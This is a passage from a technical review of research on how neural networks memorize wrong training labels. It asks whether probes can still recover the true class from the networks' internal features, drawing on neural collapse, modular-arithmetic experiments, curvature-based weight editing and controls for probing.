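where K is the number of labels, Σ_W describes how features vary within a label, Σ_B describes how the label means vary, and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which takes the place of division. A value of 0 means complete collapse.

After complete collapse, no probe on the penultimate layer could tell a cat labeled "dog" from a dog. A probe could still classify new cats correctly if their features lay near the point for "cat".

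Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, showed mathematically why training might lead there. They treated the features of each picture as numbers that training can set freely, and included penalties on large features and large output weights. With equally common labels and at least as many features as labels, the loss is lowest when every picture with label k has the features

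h = √(λ_W / (λ_H n)) × w(k).

Here w(k) holds the output layer's weights for label k, n is the number of pictures per label, and λ_W and λ_H are the strengths of the two penalties. The formula contains the label but nothing about what the picture shows. If there are more features than labels, the problem has no poor local minima in which training could get stuck. In the paper's experiments, collapse occurred in overparameterized networks even when the labels were random.

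A real network computes its features from pixels and can't place each picture wherever it likes. Nguyen and colleagues added this limitation to the theory for two classes. Their model assumes that

η d ≤ C r / D,

where η is the noise level, d is how far the mislabeled pictures have moved from the center of their true class, r is the spread of the correctly labeled pictures, D is the distance between the class centers, and C is a constant. To move the mislabeled cats all the way to the dogs (d = D), the network must accept a spread of at least ηD²/C among its correctly labeled pictures. The lowest loss is a compromise, so the mislabeled cats may stop short of the dogs.

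### Do mislabeled pictures collapse in practice?

Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with nine wide hidden layers to distinguish two classes. They changed between 2.5% and 40% of the labels and trained for 200 epochs, by which time little was changing. In an MNIST example, they plotted the features of training images of the digit 1 that were labeled 0. The center of these features had moved close to that of the features of real zeros.

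That is what collapse predicts, but the layer they measured had only two features, one per class, which leaves little room to represent both the true and the assigned label. They found a similar link between memorization and spread in wider layers, but they measured that spread among test pictures. It shows that a network that has memorized wrong labels represents new pictures of a class less similarly, which doesn't suggest that the memorized pictures keep their true class.

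*Evaluating the Fairness of Neural Collapse in Medical Image Classification* (2024) reports similar behavior in larger, more realistic datasets. The researchers labeled 25% of the unhealthy scans from one demographic group as healthy and trained networks for 200 epochs. NC1 on the training images approached zero, though more slowly than with correct labels. NC1 is an average, but there were probably enough wrongly labeled scans to affect it. In one set of chest X-rays, 91% of the images belonged to the unhealthy class, so wrongly labeled scans made up a substantial part of the much smaller "healthy" class.

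Other networks don't collapse within a normal training run. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) measured NC1 in ResNet-50 on two sets of photographs and in BERT, a language model, on two sets of texts. NC1 fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. These experiments show that fitting a training set doesn't automatically produce collapse, although they didn't study wrong labels.

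How far collapse goes may depend on how low training pushes the loss. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves for a three-layer network that the features of each class must be close together once both the loss and its gradient are small. A network can match 99% of its labels long before then, so Ketha and Ramaswamy's stopping rule may have ended some runs before much collapse occurred.

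Collapse at the penultimate layer also needn't extend to earlier layers. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested how well the nearest label mean classifies pictures at each layer. With more corrupted labels, this rule tended to work only from a deeper layer onward. This fits what Baldock and colleagues saw in VGG16, where the neighbors of mislabeled pictures switched from the true class to the assigned one only in the later layers.

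### Ten classes from five labels

Features that look collapsed can still contain information. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. NC1 fell as expected, and the features formed five tight clusters. The cluster they examined contained two smaller ones, one for each original class, and these were still there after 1,000 epochs.

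To measure how much of the original classes remained, Yang and colleagues reduced the features within each merged class to two dimensions and used a clustering algorithm to divide them into two groups. They then used the ten resulting groups as labels to train a linear probe, which classified more than 93% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, about the same accuracy as the same network trained on all ten labels. They used the true classes only to score the probe and to decide which group in each pair was which. They also proved that clusters sharing a label stay separable in a simplified one-hidden-layer network trained on artificial data.

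This weakens the argument that low NC1 means the true class is gone. A cat labeled "dog" might sit with other cats slightly to one side within the dog cluster. However, the merged labels were never wrong. "Airplane or dog" is a rule that works for new pictures, so the network could learn it without separating one dog from other dogs. To memorize a wrong label, a network has to treat one cat differently from the rest. The proportions are also less favorable, because each merged label covered two classes of equal size, whereas at p = 40% with ten classes, only 4% of the pictures labeled "dog" would be cats.

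Another experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closer to memorization. They randomly split the pictures in each class between two labels, so that half the cats were labeled "cat A" and the other half "cat B". Partway through training, the features formed ten clusters, one per real class. After the network had fitted all the labels, they formed twenty, so training on random labels had separated pictures of the same class. The two cat clusters still contained only cats, so this split did not move any cat toward the dogs.

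Li, Fan and colleagues studied networks that did memorize wrong labels. Excluding the mean of the wrong label's class, the nearest class mean was the true class's for at most 8% of the mislabeled pictures. So the small displacement that Yang and colleagues observed was either missing from those networks or did not point toward the true class's mean. A clustering method like Yang and colleagues' might still have found it.

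### Training for thousands of epochs

Accuracy that stays flat up to epoch 500 could still change later. Anagnostidis and colleagues saw no improvement in their augmented network for about 3,000 epochs before the features suddenly got better, so a long plateau can also end with a rise.

Two studies of noisy labels followed the features for longer. Sharon and Dar (2024) trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer for 4,000 epochs in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained fully connected networks for up to a million epochs in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*. The table compares these training lengths with the others.

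| Study | Labels | Longest training | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 2.5–40% noise | 200 epochs | Distance of mislabeled pictures from their true class |
| Ketha and Ramaswamy | 20–80% corruption | 500 epochs | Probe accuracy on new pictures |
| Yang and colleagues | Merged, none wrong | 1,000 epochs | Clusters of the original classes |
| Gu and colleagues, MNIST | 10–20% noise | 4,000 epochs | Neighbors of mislabeled pictures |
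| Sharon and Dar | 0% and 20% noise | 4,000 epochs | Similarity of features between epochs |
| Kubo and colleagues | 30% wrong | 100,000 to 1,000,000 epochs | Average features of mislabeled pictures |

Liu and Lu also trained on partly wrong answers for 200,000 epochs, but on modular addition rather than images. Among the image studies that went beyond 500 epochs, only Gu and colleagues measured how often the true class could be recovered for mislabeled images. The rate was nearly 100% in their wide networks, but the dataset was easy.

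Sharon and Dar found that features kept changing after the networks had fitted all their labels. In the vision transformer, most layers changed together, once when the network began to memorize and again when it had fitted every label. In the ResNet-18, only some layers changed at those times. With Adam, a common optimizer, the ResNet's first layer became more similar to an untrained layer than to itself at the best early epochs. Their similarity measures can show that a layer has changed, but not whether it has lost the true class. Still, the results suggest that Ketha and Ramaswamy's curves, which include no transformers, may not apply to transformers.

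Kubo and colleagues gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 pictures a wrong label. They trained their largest network, with six hidden layers, for 100,000 epochs and two smaller ones for a million. Comparing epochs exaggerates the difference from other studies, because each epoch here had only 98 very small weight updates. The largest network still received 9.8 million updates, compared with at most 940,000 for Ketha and Ramaswamy's MNIST MLP.

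The largest network fitted only the correct labels for the first 100 epochs. It then learned the wrong ones, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000. After that, the test loss fell again even though the network had fitted the wrong labels well, so a network's output can partly recover without the network unlearning those labels.

Kubo and colleagues averaged the features of all correctly labeled frogs, did the same for all mislabeled frogs, and computed the cosine between the two averages. They repeated this for every class and layer. The averages moved apart during training, most of all in the deep layers. In the two deeper networks, this began at around epoch 1,000, when the networks started to fit the wrong labels rapidly. In the shallowest network, the averages began to separate at around epoch 30,000 and separated less.

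This is the clearest evidence from a long run that mislabeled pictures move away from their true class. We can't calculate a recovery rate from it, because the result is an average over mislabeled frogs with nine different wrong labels. Gu and colleagues, in contrast, found that mislabeled MNIST pictures stayed among their own class. The paper attributes the difference to Gu and colleagues' much smaller network and reports further experiments to support this explanation. The difference could also be partly because MNIST is an easier dataset than CIFAR-10.

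Similarly, test pictures that the two deeper networks classified correctly had average features close to those of correctly labeled training pictures, while the average features of misclassified test pictures were closer to those of mislabeled training pictures. Some of this is bound to happen in the deep layers, because grouping pictures by the network's answer also groups them by the features that produced it.

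After 100,000 epochs, one neuron in the second hidden layer of the largest network was far more active than the others. Its average activity differed between true classes but was nearly the same for every assigned label, even among the mislabeled pictures. Kubo and colleagues think this neuron helps the network compress what pictures have in common, which would leave the later layers free to fit the wrong labels. They did not remove the neuron to test this. A difference in averages isn't enough to identify the class of an individual picture, and a layer so close to the pixels might show such differences whatever labels the network had learned.

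## Why can the output become wrong while the features stay informative?

Kubo and colleagues could only guess what their unusually active neuron does, because nobody can write down the rule for telling whether a photograph shows a frog. Liu and Lu studied a task whose rule is known exactly. They trained networks on addition modulo 113, where 100 + 50 gives 37, and worked out which parts of the weights hold the rule and which hold the wrong answers.

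### Addition with waves

The numbers from 0 to 112 form 12,769 ordered pairs. Liu and Lu used half of them for training and replaced up to 80% of the answers with wrong ones, drawn evenly from the other 112 numbers. At 80%, only about 1,280 correct answers remained in the training set.

The network has a single hidden layer. Each hidden neuron has three lists of 113 weights: u for the first number, v for the second and w for the possible answers. For the pair a and b, the answer c gets the score

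Σ w(c) φ(u(a) + v(b)),

added up over all neurons, plus a constant for each answer. The function φ is ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves the others unchanged.

In a typical trained neuron, all three lists rise and fall in regular waves as the number goes from 0 to 112. Earlier mathematical work shows how waves can add numbers. For a network that squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU, an exact solution gives every neuron the weights

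u(a) = λ cos(2πωa/113 + α),
v(b) = λ cos(2πωb/113 + β),
w(c) = λ cos(2πωc/113 + γ), with α + β = γ.

The frequency ω is the number of full waves between 0 and 113, and the phases α, β and γ determine where each wave starts. Squaring u(a) + v(b) produces the product of two cosines, which contains the cosine of the sum of their angles. After multiplication by w(c), one of the resulting terms is proportional to

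cos(2πω(a + b − c)/113).

The phases drop out of this term because α + β = γ, and the term is largest when c is the right answer. The other terms still depend on the phases, so they cancel across neurons with suitably different phases. There are 56 possible frequencies, and the cosines summed over all of them equal 56 for the right answer and −½ for each of the others.

Nobody has found an exact solution of this kind for ReLU networks, but the trained networks came close to one. In networks trained on data with 30% wrong answers, the phases of most neurons roughly satisfied α + β = γ. The relation held less well as the share of wrong answers increased.

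### Keeping one frequency per neuron

Fourier analysis expresses any list of 113 numbers as a sum of waves. For each neuron, Liu and Lu found the strongest frequency in w and kept only that frequency in w, u and v. They put everything they removed into a second network and tested the two networks separately.

The filtered network had near-perfect accuracy on new pairs, even when 80% of the training answers were wrong. The other network still reproduced many of the wrong training answers but performed poorly on new pairs. The original network had therefore learned to add, but the weights that stored the wrong answers also affected its output for new pairs.

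The filter may supply part of the answer, because its designer knew that the solution consists of waves. Filtering also improved networks trained only on correct answers, so it does more than remove memorized errors. But the filter keeps the phases that training produced, and with random phases the right answer would not stand out. Liu and Lu also replaced ReLU after training, either with squaring or with a mirrored version that responds only to negative inputs. Accuracy on new pairs stayed the same or improved, while the fit to the wrong answers got worse. This supports their view that the weights encode the rule in a form close to the exact solution.

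The filter doesn't divide the network cleanly, since the outputs of the two parts don't add up to the original output. It also changes the hidden layer, so we can't infer from its success how well a probe would do on the unfiltered features. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to testing this, Liu and Lu changed only the output layer of a transformer trained on the same task, keeping the layer's 20 strongest frequencies. The fit to the wrong answers fell from 100% to 36.8%, while accuracy on new pairs rose from 76.8% to 87.8%. The features therefore held more information about the right answers than the original output layer used.

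These accuracies are for new pairs. Liu and Lu did not check the filtered networks against the true answers for the mislabeled training pairs, although the same waves should work for those pairs too.

### Why removing whole neurons works less well

If some neurons held the rule and others the wrong answers, one could repair the network by deleting the second group. Liu and Lu tried this with a measure that doesn't require knowing about waves. The strength of a neuron is

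max|w| × φ(max|u| + max|v|),

roughly the largest contribution it could make to any answer. They ranked the neurons by strength and kept as many of the strongest as gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs with correct answers.

Keeping only selected neurons helped, mainly when there was little noise, but much less than filtering did. Ranking neurons by how wave-like their weights are worked about equally well. Filtering the selected neurons still gave a worse result than filtering the whole network, so the discarded neurons must have held part of the rule.

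In very wide networks, the neurons that were best for new pairs did not overlap with the smallest group of weak neurons that could reproduce the wrong answers. This doesn't show that separate neurons handle the two tasks, because the network may also store the wrong answers outside that group. The filtering result suggests that many neurons contribute both to handling new pairs and to reproducing the wrong answers.

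In another experiment, Liu and Lu forced some networks to use the same weights for both numbers, so that a + b and b + a always got the same answer. This doesn't interfere with addition, because the correct sum is the same in either order. But random wrong answers usually differ between the two orders, so memorizing them requires telling the orders apart, and these networks could not fit them all. A wide enough network could fit them all when both orders had the same wrong answer.

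### Wrong labels in weak directions

The same idea applies to pictures, although they don't come with a known set of waves. Correctly labeled cat pictures change the weights in similar directions because they share whatever makes them cats. To output "dog" for one mislabeled cat, a network has to use details that distinguish it from the other cats. Each wrong label therefore changes the weights in its own direction, which barely affects how the network handles most other pictures.

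A rough calculation shows how little memorizing one wrong label can affect other pictures. Suppose a linear classifier answers "cat" if the score is positive, and the features shared by all cats give each cat a score of s. Each cat i also has p random details zᵢ, which are independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. To make the classifier answer "dog" for cat i, training can subtract c zᵢ from the weights. This lowers the cat's score by c‖zᵢ‖², or about cp, so c has to be slightly larger than s/p. The score of another cat j changes by c zᵢ·zⱼ, which is typically about c√p, or s/√p.

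With 10,000 details, one memorized label changes the score of another cat by about 1%. The changes from m memorized labels have random signs, so together they come to about

s √(m/p).

With 100 wrong labels, the disturbance is 10% of the original score, and the classifier still labels new cats as cats. As m approaches p, the disturbance becomes as large as the original score, and the classifier gets some new cats wrong. The calculation also becomes less accurate there, because the memorized labels interfere with each other. The shared features still contribute to the score, and a classifier that used only their contribution would be right. Averaging features by class, as the class-mean probe does, is one way to cancel the individual details.

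### Removing the weak directions

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested this account by deleting such directions. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% random labels. They found the directions using curvature, which describes how sharply the loss (the error that training reduces) rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorized picture, the curvature can be high in the directions that store its label. But those directions differ from picture to picture, so their average curvature over the dataset is low. Directions shared by many pictures have a high average.

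The full table of curvatures is far too large to compute, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For one weight matrix, it needs two averages over a sample of training pictures:

A = average of a aᵀ, G = average of g gᵀ,

where a holds the numbers entering the layer and g holds the gradient at its output. Each average has its own principal directions, with a strength for each. Pairing direction i of G with direction j of A gives one component of the weight matrix, and its curvature is approximately the product of the two strengths, λᵢμⱼ. Merullo and colleagues kept the components with the highest curvature until they had 75% of the total, then set the rest to zero. They did this in the fully connected parts of the first and last blocks.

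For comparison, they used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the weight matrix itself is largest, and kept only those. The table shows the results.

| Network | Assigned label on mislabeled training pictures | True label on the same pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Only the largest directions | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
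| Only high-curvature directions | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

Without further training, the edited network identified the true class of the mislabeled pictures almost as often as that of new ones. For most of the mislabeled pictures, the weights could still compute the true class, but a removable part of the weights had overridden it. This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from the mislabeled pictures themselves.

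This result has limits, though. The network had fitted only about four fifths of its wrong labels, and 10% is a low noise level. Calculating curvature requires no labels, but Merullo and colleagues used the known wrong labels to choose which blocks to edit. The edit also changed the first block, which altered the features in all later blocks, so we cannot tell from this result whether the true class was readable from the original features at any particular layer. The network also did not recover completely, since the same design reached 77.2% on new pictures when trained on correct labels.

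Bathula, in *On the Geometry of Memorization*, found a similar contrast by measuring how irregularly a network's features change as its input changes. The irregularity was spread smoothly over the inputs when the labels were structured, but concentrated in sparse, high spikes when they were random. We would expect this pattern if each memorized label affects only inputs close to its own example.

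Memorized answers also depend on fewer neurons. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023), the researchers trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. For one picture at a time, they switched off the most important neurons or convolutional channels until the answer changed. They had to switch off 5.1 on average for mislabeled pictures and 15.7 for correctly labeled ones, and doing so reduced accuracy on the remaining pictures less when the label was wrong. The new answer did not have to be the true class, so the experiment shows that memorized answers are fragile but not whether the features still contain the true class.

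It also doesn't contradict the arithmetic result, because a neuron that supports one memorized label can have other functions too. Maini and colleagues obtained a cleaner separation by keeping some neurons active for every picture during training and assigning others to individual pictures. Switching off the assigned neurons after training cut the fit to the wrong CIFAR-10 labels from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised test accuracy from 79.3% to 82.7%. The fit to correct labels fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, and many of the correctly labeled pictures that the network no longer fit were ambiguous or unusual.

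### What theory proves

The early-learning theorem of Liu and colleagues does not cover hidden layers. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, analyze a convolutional network with one hidden layer and two classes. Each input has two patches. One contains the class signal, which is +μ or −μ, and the other contains random noise ξ that has nothing to do with the class. During training, the weights of a hidden filter always have the form

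w = w₀ + jγ μ/‖μ‖² + Σ ρᵢ ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖².

Here w₀ is the filter's starting weight, j is +1 or −1 depending on which class the filter's output counts toward, γ is how much the filter has learned about the signal, and ρᵢ is how much it has learned about the noise patch of training example i.

At the end of the first stage, γ is larger than every relevant ρᵢ, and the network assigns all mislabeled examples to their true class. Later, for a fixed share of the mislabeled examples, the average ρᵢ for the assigned class overtakes the average γ for the true class, and the output switches to the assigned label. Han and colleagues do not study probes, but their formula suggests why a probe could still recover the true class. A mislabeled example's signal patch still activates the filters for its true class, while its noise patch activates those for the assigned class. The output layer, whose weights are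 fixed in this model, sums the activations for each class, and the network predicts the class with the larger total.

They also prove that the error on test examples ends up being at least half the smaller of the two classes' noise rates. But they build the test examples from the noise patches of the training set, with some fresh noise added. If a test example contains the patch of a mislabeled training example, the network's memory of that patch pushes the output toward the label assigned in training, which is wrong for the test example about half the time. The bound therefore does not explain errors on pictures whose details are entirely new.

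A second line of theory uses data that no linear classifier can handle. The examples form four clusters, with one class centered at μ₁ and −μ₁ and the other at μ₂ and −μ₂, an arrangement known as XOR. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, flip a small constant fraction of the labels and train a network with one hidden layer. After a single step, it fits every training label, including the wrong ones, but does no better than guessing on new examples. At that point it behaves much like the linear classifier

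sign(Σ yᵢ xᵢ · x),

where yᵢ is the assigned label, +1 or −1. For a training example, its own term in the sum is by far the largest, because the examples are almost perpendicular to one another. For a new example, no term stands out, and the opposite clusters within each class cancel. With more steps, the hidden neurons line up with the cluster centers. The network then classifies nearly all new examples correctly while still fitting every wrong label.

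In this setting, any harm that memorization does to the output for new examples is gone by the end of the training steps the proof covers. The proof requires more input dimensions than the square of the number of training examples, which makes √(m/p) negligible in the rough calculation above. CIFAR-10 instead has far more training pictures (50,000) than input dimensions (3,072). A deep network can create many more directions in its hidden layers, so one can't simply put 3,072 into the formula. But the comparison suggests why wrong labels are harmless in the theorem and harmful in most of the experiments. It also fits the observation that very wide networks often do better than networks barely large enough to fit their labels. The proof does not show whether the accuracy would last with more training.

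### Do the informative features come first?

A common explanation is that networks learn useful features from the correct labels early in training, and that only their late layers then change to memorize the wrong ones. If so, the informative features are left over from before memorization.

In theory, a network can learn the true classes before or after it memorizes the wrong labels. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023), in *Random Feature Amplification*, study the same four clusters but with a stronger class signal relative to the noise. After a fixed number of steps, their network assigns every example its true class, including the mislabeled ones. Xu and colleagues' network memorizes the wrong labels first, which they attribute to the weaker signal in their setup.

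Liu and Lu's networks also memorized first, quickly reaching 100% accuracy on the training answers, including the wrong ones. Their accuracy on new pairs rose substantially only much later. The rule appeared after memorization, so it can't be left over from before. Stronger weight decay made this rise happen earlier with two of the three main optimizers Liu and Lu tried. Weight decay may not be necessary, though, since Xu and colleagues found the same delay without any explicit regularization.

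Liu and Lu explain the networks' slight head start on the wrong answers by the progress per example. If L_c and L_n are the losses summed over the correctly and wrongly labeled examples, a small training step reduces the loss per wrongly labeled example in proportion to

⟨∇L_n, ∇L_c + ∇L_n⟩ / (number of wrongly labeled examples).

The bracket measures how well the network's step agrees with the direction that helps it fit the wrong labels. At the start of training, it was larger for the wrong labels than for the correct ones, even though the directions for the two groups partly opposed each other. In full-batch training, the direction that helps fit the wrong labels stays consistent from step to step. With small batches, a direction that helps the network memorize one batch's wrong labels seldom helps with the next batch.

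The supporting experiment on MNIST is weak. With 5% wrong labels, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels after one epoch and only 2.86% of the correct ones. But a network that had memorized nothing could produce about the same figures. If it gives the true class for 2.86% of all digits, it gives one of the nine other classes for the remaining 97.14%, and will match about 10.79% of the wrong labels by chance if they are spread evenly over those classes. After the second epoch, the network matched 46.29% of the correct labels and 6.47% of the wrong ones, when about 5.97% of the wrong labels would match by chance. The arithmetic result doesn't have this problem, because with 112 possible wrong answers, the network would rarely match a wrong label by chance.

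For images, the evidence still suggests that informative features usually form before the network memorizes the wrong labels, since Ketha and Ramaswamy's probes were in most cases most accurate early in training. The arithmetic networks show that informative features can also form later, while the network still outputs the wrong labels.

### Is memorization confined to the late layers?

Experiments support the claim about late layers. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, found that memorization occurred mostly in the deeper layers and hardly affected the early ones. When they reset the last few layers to their weights from before memorization, the network again did well on new pictures. These findings agree with the layer-by-layer neighbor votes of Baldock and colleagues.

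Two other experiments suggest that earlier layers also help memorize wrong labels. Maini and colleagues reset one layer at a time to its untrained weights, froze the others and retrained that layer on correctly labeled pictures only. For most layers, including the last few, the network went back to giving nearly all the mislabeled pictures their wrong labels, although the retrained layer had not been trained on them. The remaining layers must have held enough information to reproduce those labels. If the wrong labels don't return, however, this doesn't prove that the original layer stored them, because the retrained layer may have found a different solution. Gupta, Saha and Rai (2026), in *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, joined layers from a network trained on noisy labels to layers from one trained on correct labels. Replacing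 the early noisy layers with clean ones sharply reduced memorization, so the early layers do contribute to it. But noisy early layers followed by clean deep ones could not memorize perfectly, which suggests that the deep layers matter more. Smith, Mannering and Marcu, in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks trained on entirely different tasks, so a successful join does not prove that two layers represent the same information.

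Maini and colleagues also compared the average gradients of correctly and wrongly labeled pictures. In every layer, the two pointed in nearly opposite directions for most of the time the network was memorizing the wrong labels. They take this as a sign that memorizing wrong labels interferes with learning the correct ones. The result doesn't rule out that the network stores the wrong labels in weak directions, because averaging over many mislabeled pictures cancels the directions specific to each one and leaves mostly the part they share, which works against the true classes.

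Resetting several layers may work where resetting one does not, because the network stores the wrong labels across many layers. Dankers and Titov found this in text classification in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024). They trained four 12-layer language models on 12 tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a movie review, with 15% of the labels wrong. They then replaced layers with those of a model trained on the original labels, or retrained them on correctly labeled texts. Changing any single layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorization. In the two tasks they examined most closely, undoing it completely required changing 7 to 10 layers.

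As the mislabeled texts passed through the layers, their features moved gradually from the true class toward the assigned one. Deeper layers mattered more for memorization in tasks where the model did better on new texts. Gradual movement would explain how early layers can take part in memorization and still keep the true class readable. Each layer has to move the features of a cat mislabeled as a dog only slightly toward those of dogs, and later layers can add to the shift until the network outputs "dog".

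The same process could explain why, in Gu and colleagues' ResNet-18, the neighbors of mislabeled pictures already came from the assigned class at the penultimate layer. A difference that starts in a weak direction can grow, and in that network it had apparently come to dominate the features before the output layer.

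## Does the true class come from training, or from the input and the probe?

Photographs of cats resemble each other before any network processes them. A probe might therefore find the class "cat" in the raw pixels, or in the features that a network with random weights computes from them. If that explains the results, a network that memorized the label "dog" for a picture of a cat only preserves the picture's resemblance to other cat pictures, and it is the probe that learned to identify the class from that resemblance.

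Part of this objection is certainly right. As *Before the Choice* (2026) notes for language models, a network without randomness computes its internal states from the input, so they can't contain information that the input lacks. For a picture x with true class Y and features φ(x),

I(Y; φ(x)) ≤ I(Y; x),

where I is the mutual information. Training can only change how easily a simple probe can read the class, and whether later layers make use of it. That leaves three claims, each harder to establish than the one before: a probe can decode the true class from the features, training made it easier to decode, and the network uses it to compute its answer. A high probe score supports only the claim about decoding.

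### Probes on raw pixels

In 2025, Ketha and Ramaswamy ran MASC directly on the pixels, though only for their fully connected networks. Later layers often gave higher accuracy than the pixels, both on new pictures and on the true labels of the training set, so these networks did more than pass the pixels along.

MASC was usually less accurate on the first hidden layer, which has only 128 units, than on the pixels, and its accuracy rose again in the wider layers that follow. Everything those layers receive comes from the 128 units, so they can't have regained lost information. They must have rearranged what was left into a form that suits MASC. A probe's accuracy measures how easily the probe can read the class, which can increase while the amount of information decreases.

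### Probes on untrained networks

An untrained network is a better control than the pixels, because it has the same layers and the same number of features as the trained one. Before training, all of Ketha and Ramaswamy's networks classified new pictures at about chance, but MASC scored well above chance on their features. This is expected, since random layers tend to give similar pictures similar features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests that random networks can preserve or even amplify structure in their inputs.

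At corruption degrees above 20%, the MASC probe on the untrained network was more accurate than the trained network's output. So a probe that is more accurate than the output of a network that memorized wrong labels doesn't show that training contributed anything. Testing that requires comparing the same probe before and after training.

Ketha and Ramaswamy compared trained and untrained networks in 2026, using the best layer in each case. At lower corruption degrees, both MASC and VeLPIC did better on the trained network in every combination of network and dataset. At higher degrees, MASC did better on the untrained network in four cases: AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at p = 60% and 80%, and the MLPs on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at p = 80%.

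The MNIST case had one of the widest gaps between MASC's accuracy and the network's. But MASC scored even higher on that network before training, so training on mostly wrong labels had made the digits harder for MASC to classify. VeLPIC, by contrast, was more accurate after training in every case except AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at p = 80%. Whether training helped can therefore depend on the probe.

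Training also added little in ResNet-18, although this network is not on the list of exceptions. On the first two measured layers, MASC's accuracy at high corruption hardly rose from epoch 0, so random weights were enough for most of its 44% accuracy at p = 80%.

How large must the difference between trained and untrained networks be? *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a standard significance test. The experimenter fits the probe to B untrained networks and computes

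p-value = (1 + number of untrained networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

The paper applies this to BERT, with a linear probe that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative. The probe did much better than chance at every layer of the trained model, but not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomly initialized copies. Ketha and Ramaswamy averaged over three runs, and with three untrained networks the p-value can't fall below 1/4. A large difference would still be persuasive, but the differences they found are small, so more runs are needed.

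### Graph networks before training

Li and colleagues also tested untrained networks on their graph tasks. They used correct answers to fit a linear model to the features, then measured the model's average percentage error on new graphs.

| Network and task | Untrained | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Max-sum, largest number of connections | 12.74% | 0.37% |
| Max-sum, largest node value | 54.28% | 3.08% |
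| Max-max, largest node value | 0.79% | 0.01% |
| DeepSet, largest node value | 0.00005% | 0.00001% |

When Li and colleagues trained the max-sum network to count connections from noisy answers, the error stayed below 5% for all three kinds of added noise, compared with 12.74% without training. Training therefore improved the features even though the answers were noisy.

DeepSet is different because its architecture already takes a maximum over the nodes. A linear model can therefore read the largest value almost perfectly from DeepSet's features even when the weights are random. The features also remained useful after training on wrong answers, but this is weak evidence about what training does, because there was almost nothing left to learn.

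The appendix has no such comparison for images, and one of the image results is hard to interpret without it. Li and colleagues trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with DivideMix and fitted a linear model to its features. The linear model's accuracy was 38.6%, 38.6%, 38.8% and 38.2% at 20%, 50%, 80% and 90% uniform noise. Because the accuracy barely changed as label noise increased, it may come mostly from the pixels and the architecture. Probing the same network before training would test this.

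### Layer size and the choice of layer

MASC usually did best on the layers with the most features. Ketha and Ramaswamy found that among equally large layers, position in the network made little difference. A wide layer computes many different combinations of the pixels. Even if those combinations are random, a probe can build more complicated rules from them than from the pixels alone.

Differences in layer size make it hard to say where in a network the true class survives. In ResNet-18, the measured layers shrink from 16,384 features near the input to 512 near the output, while a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers. If MASC does worse in the later layers, the cause may be memorization or the smaller number of features available to the probe. Extra features don't help every probe, however, since VeLPIC did much worse than MASC on the largest ResNet-18 layers. One remedy is to project every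 layer onto the same number of random directions before probing. Comparing a layer with its own untrained version also avoids the problem, because both have the same size.

Picking the layer that does best on the test pictures also biases the comparison in the probe's favor, because the probe gets several attempts and the network gets only one. With 10,000 test pictures and an accuracy near 50%, sampling error is about 0.5 percentage points. The best of nine equally good layers would then look about 0.7 points better than it is, or less if the layers get the same pictures wrong. This bias is too small to explain ResNet-18's gain of 24 points at p = 80%, but it could explain AlexNet's gain of 0.1 points on Tiny ImageNet at the same p.

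Claims about "at least one layer" are weaker still. In 2025, Ketha and Ramaswamy reported that MASC with true labels did better on the trained network than on the untrained one in at least one layer of every model. The MLPs have four hidden layers. If training made no difference and each layer had a 50% chance of doing better, at least one would do so 94% of the time. The true figure is lower because the layers aren't independent. Comparing the best trained layer with the best untrained one is a fairer test.

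### Control tasks

Another problem is that a probe fitted with true labels may learn the task itself. Given 50,000 correctly labeled pictures, even a probe on raw pixels will learn something about cats. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can learn without help from meaningful features.

They studied ELMo, a language model, using probes that label each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with such labels. The probe has to recognize each word and remember its label. They define

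selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could have done well mostly by memorizing words.

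Selectivity can also show an effect of training that accuracy doesn't. A linear probe had nearly the same accuracy on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) as on an untrained network (96.3%), but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained network and more on learned properties in ELMo.
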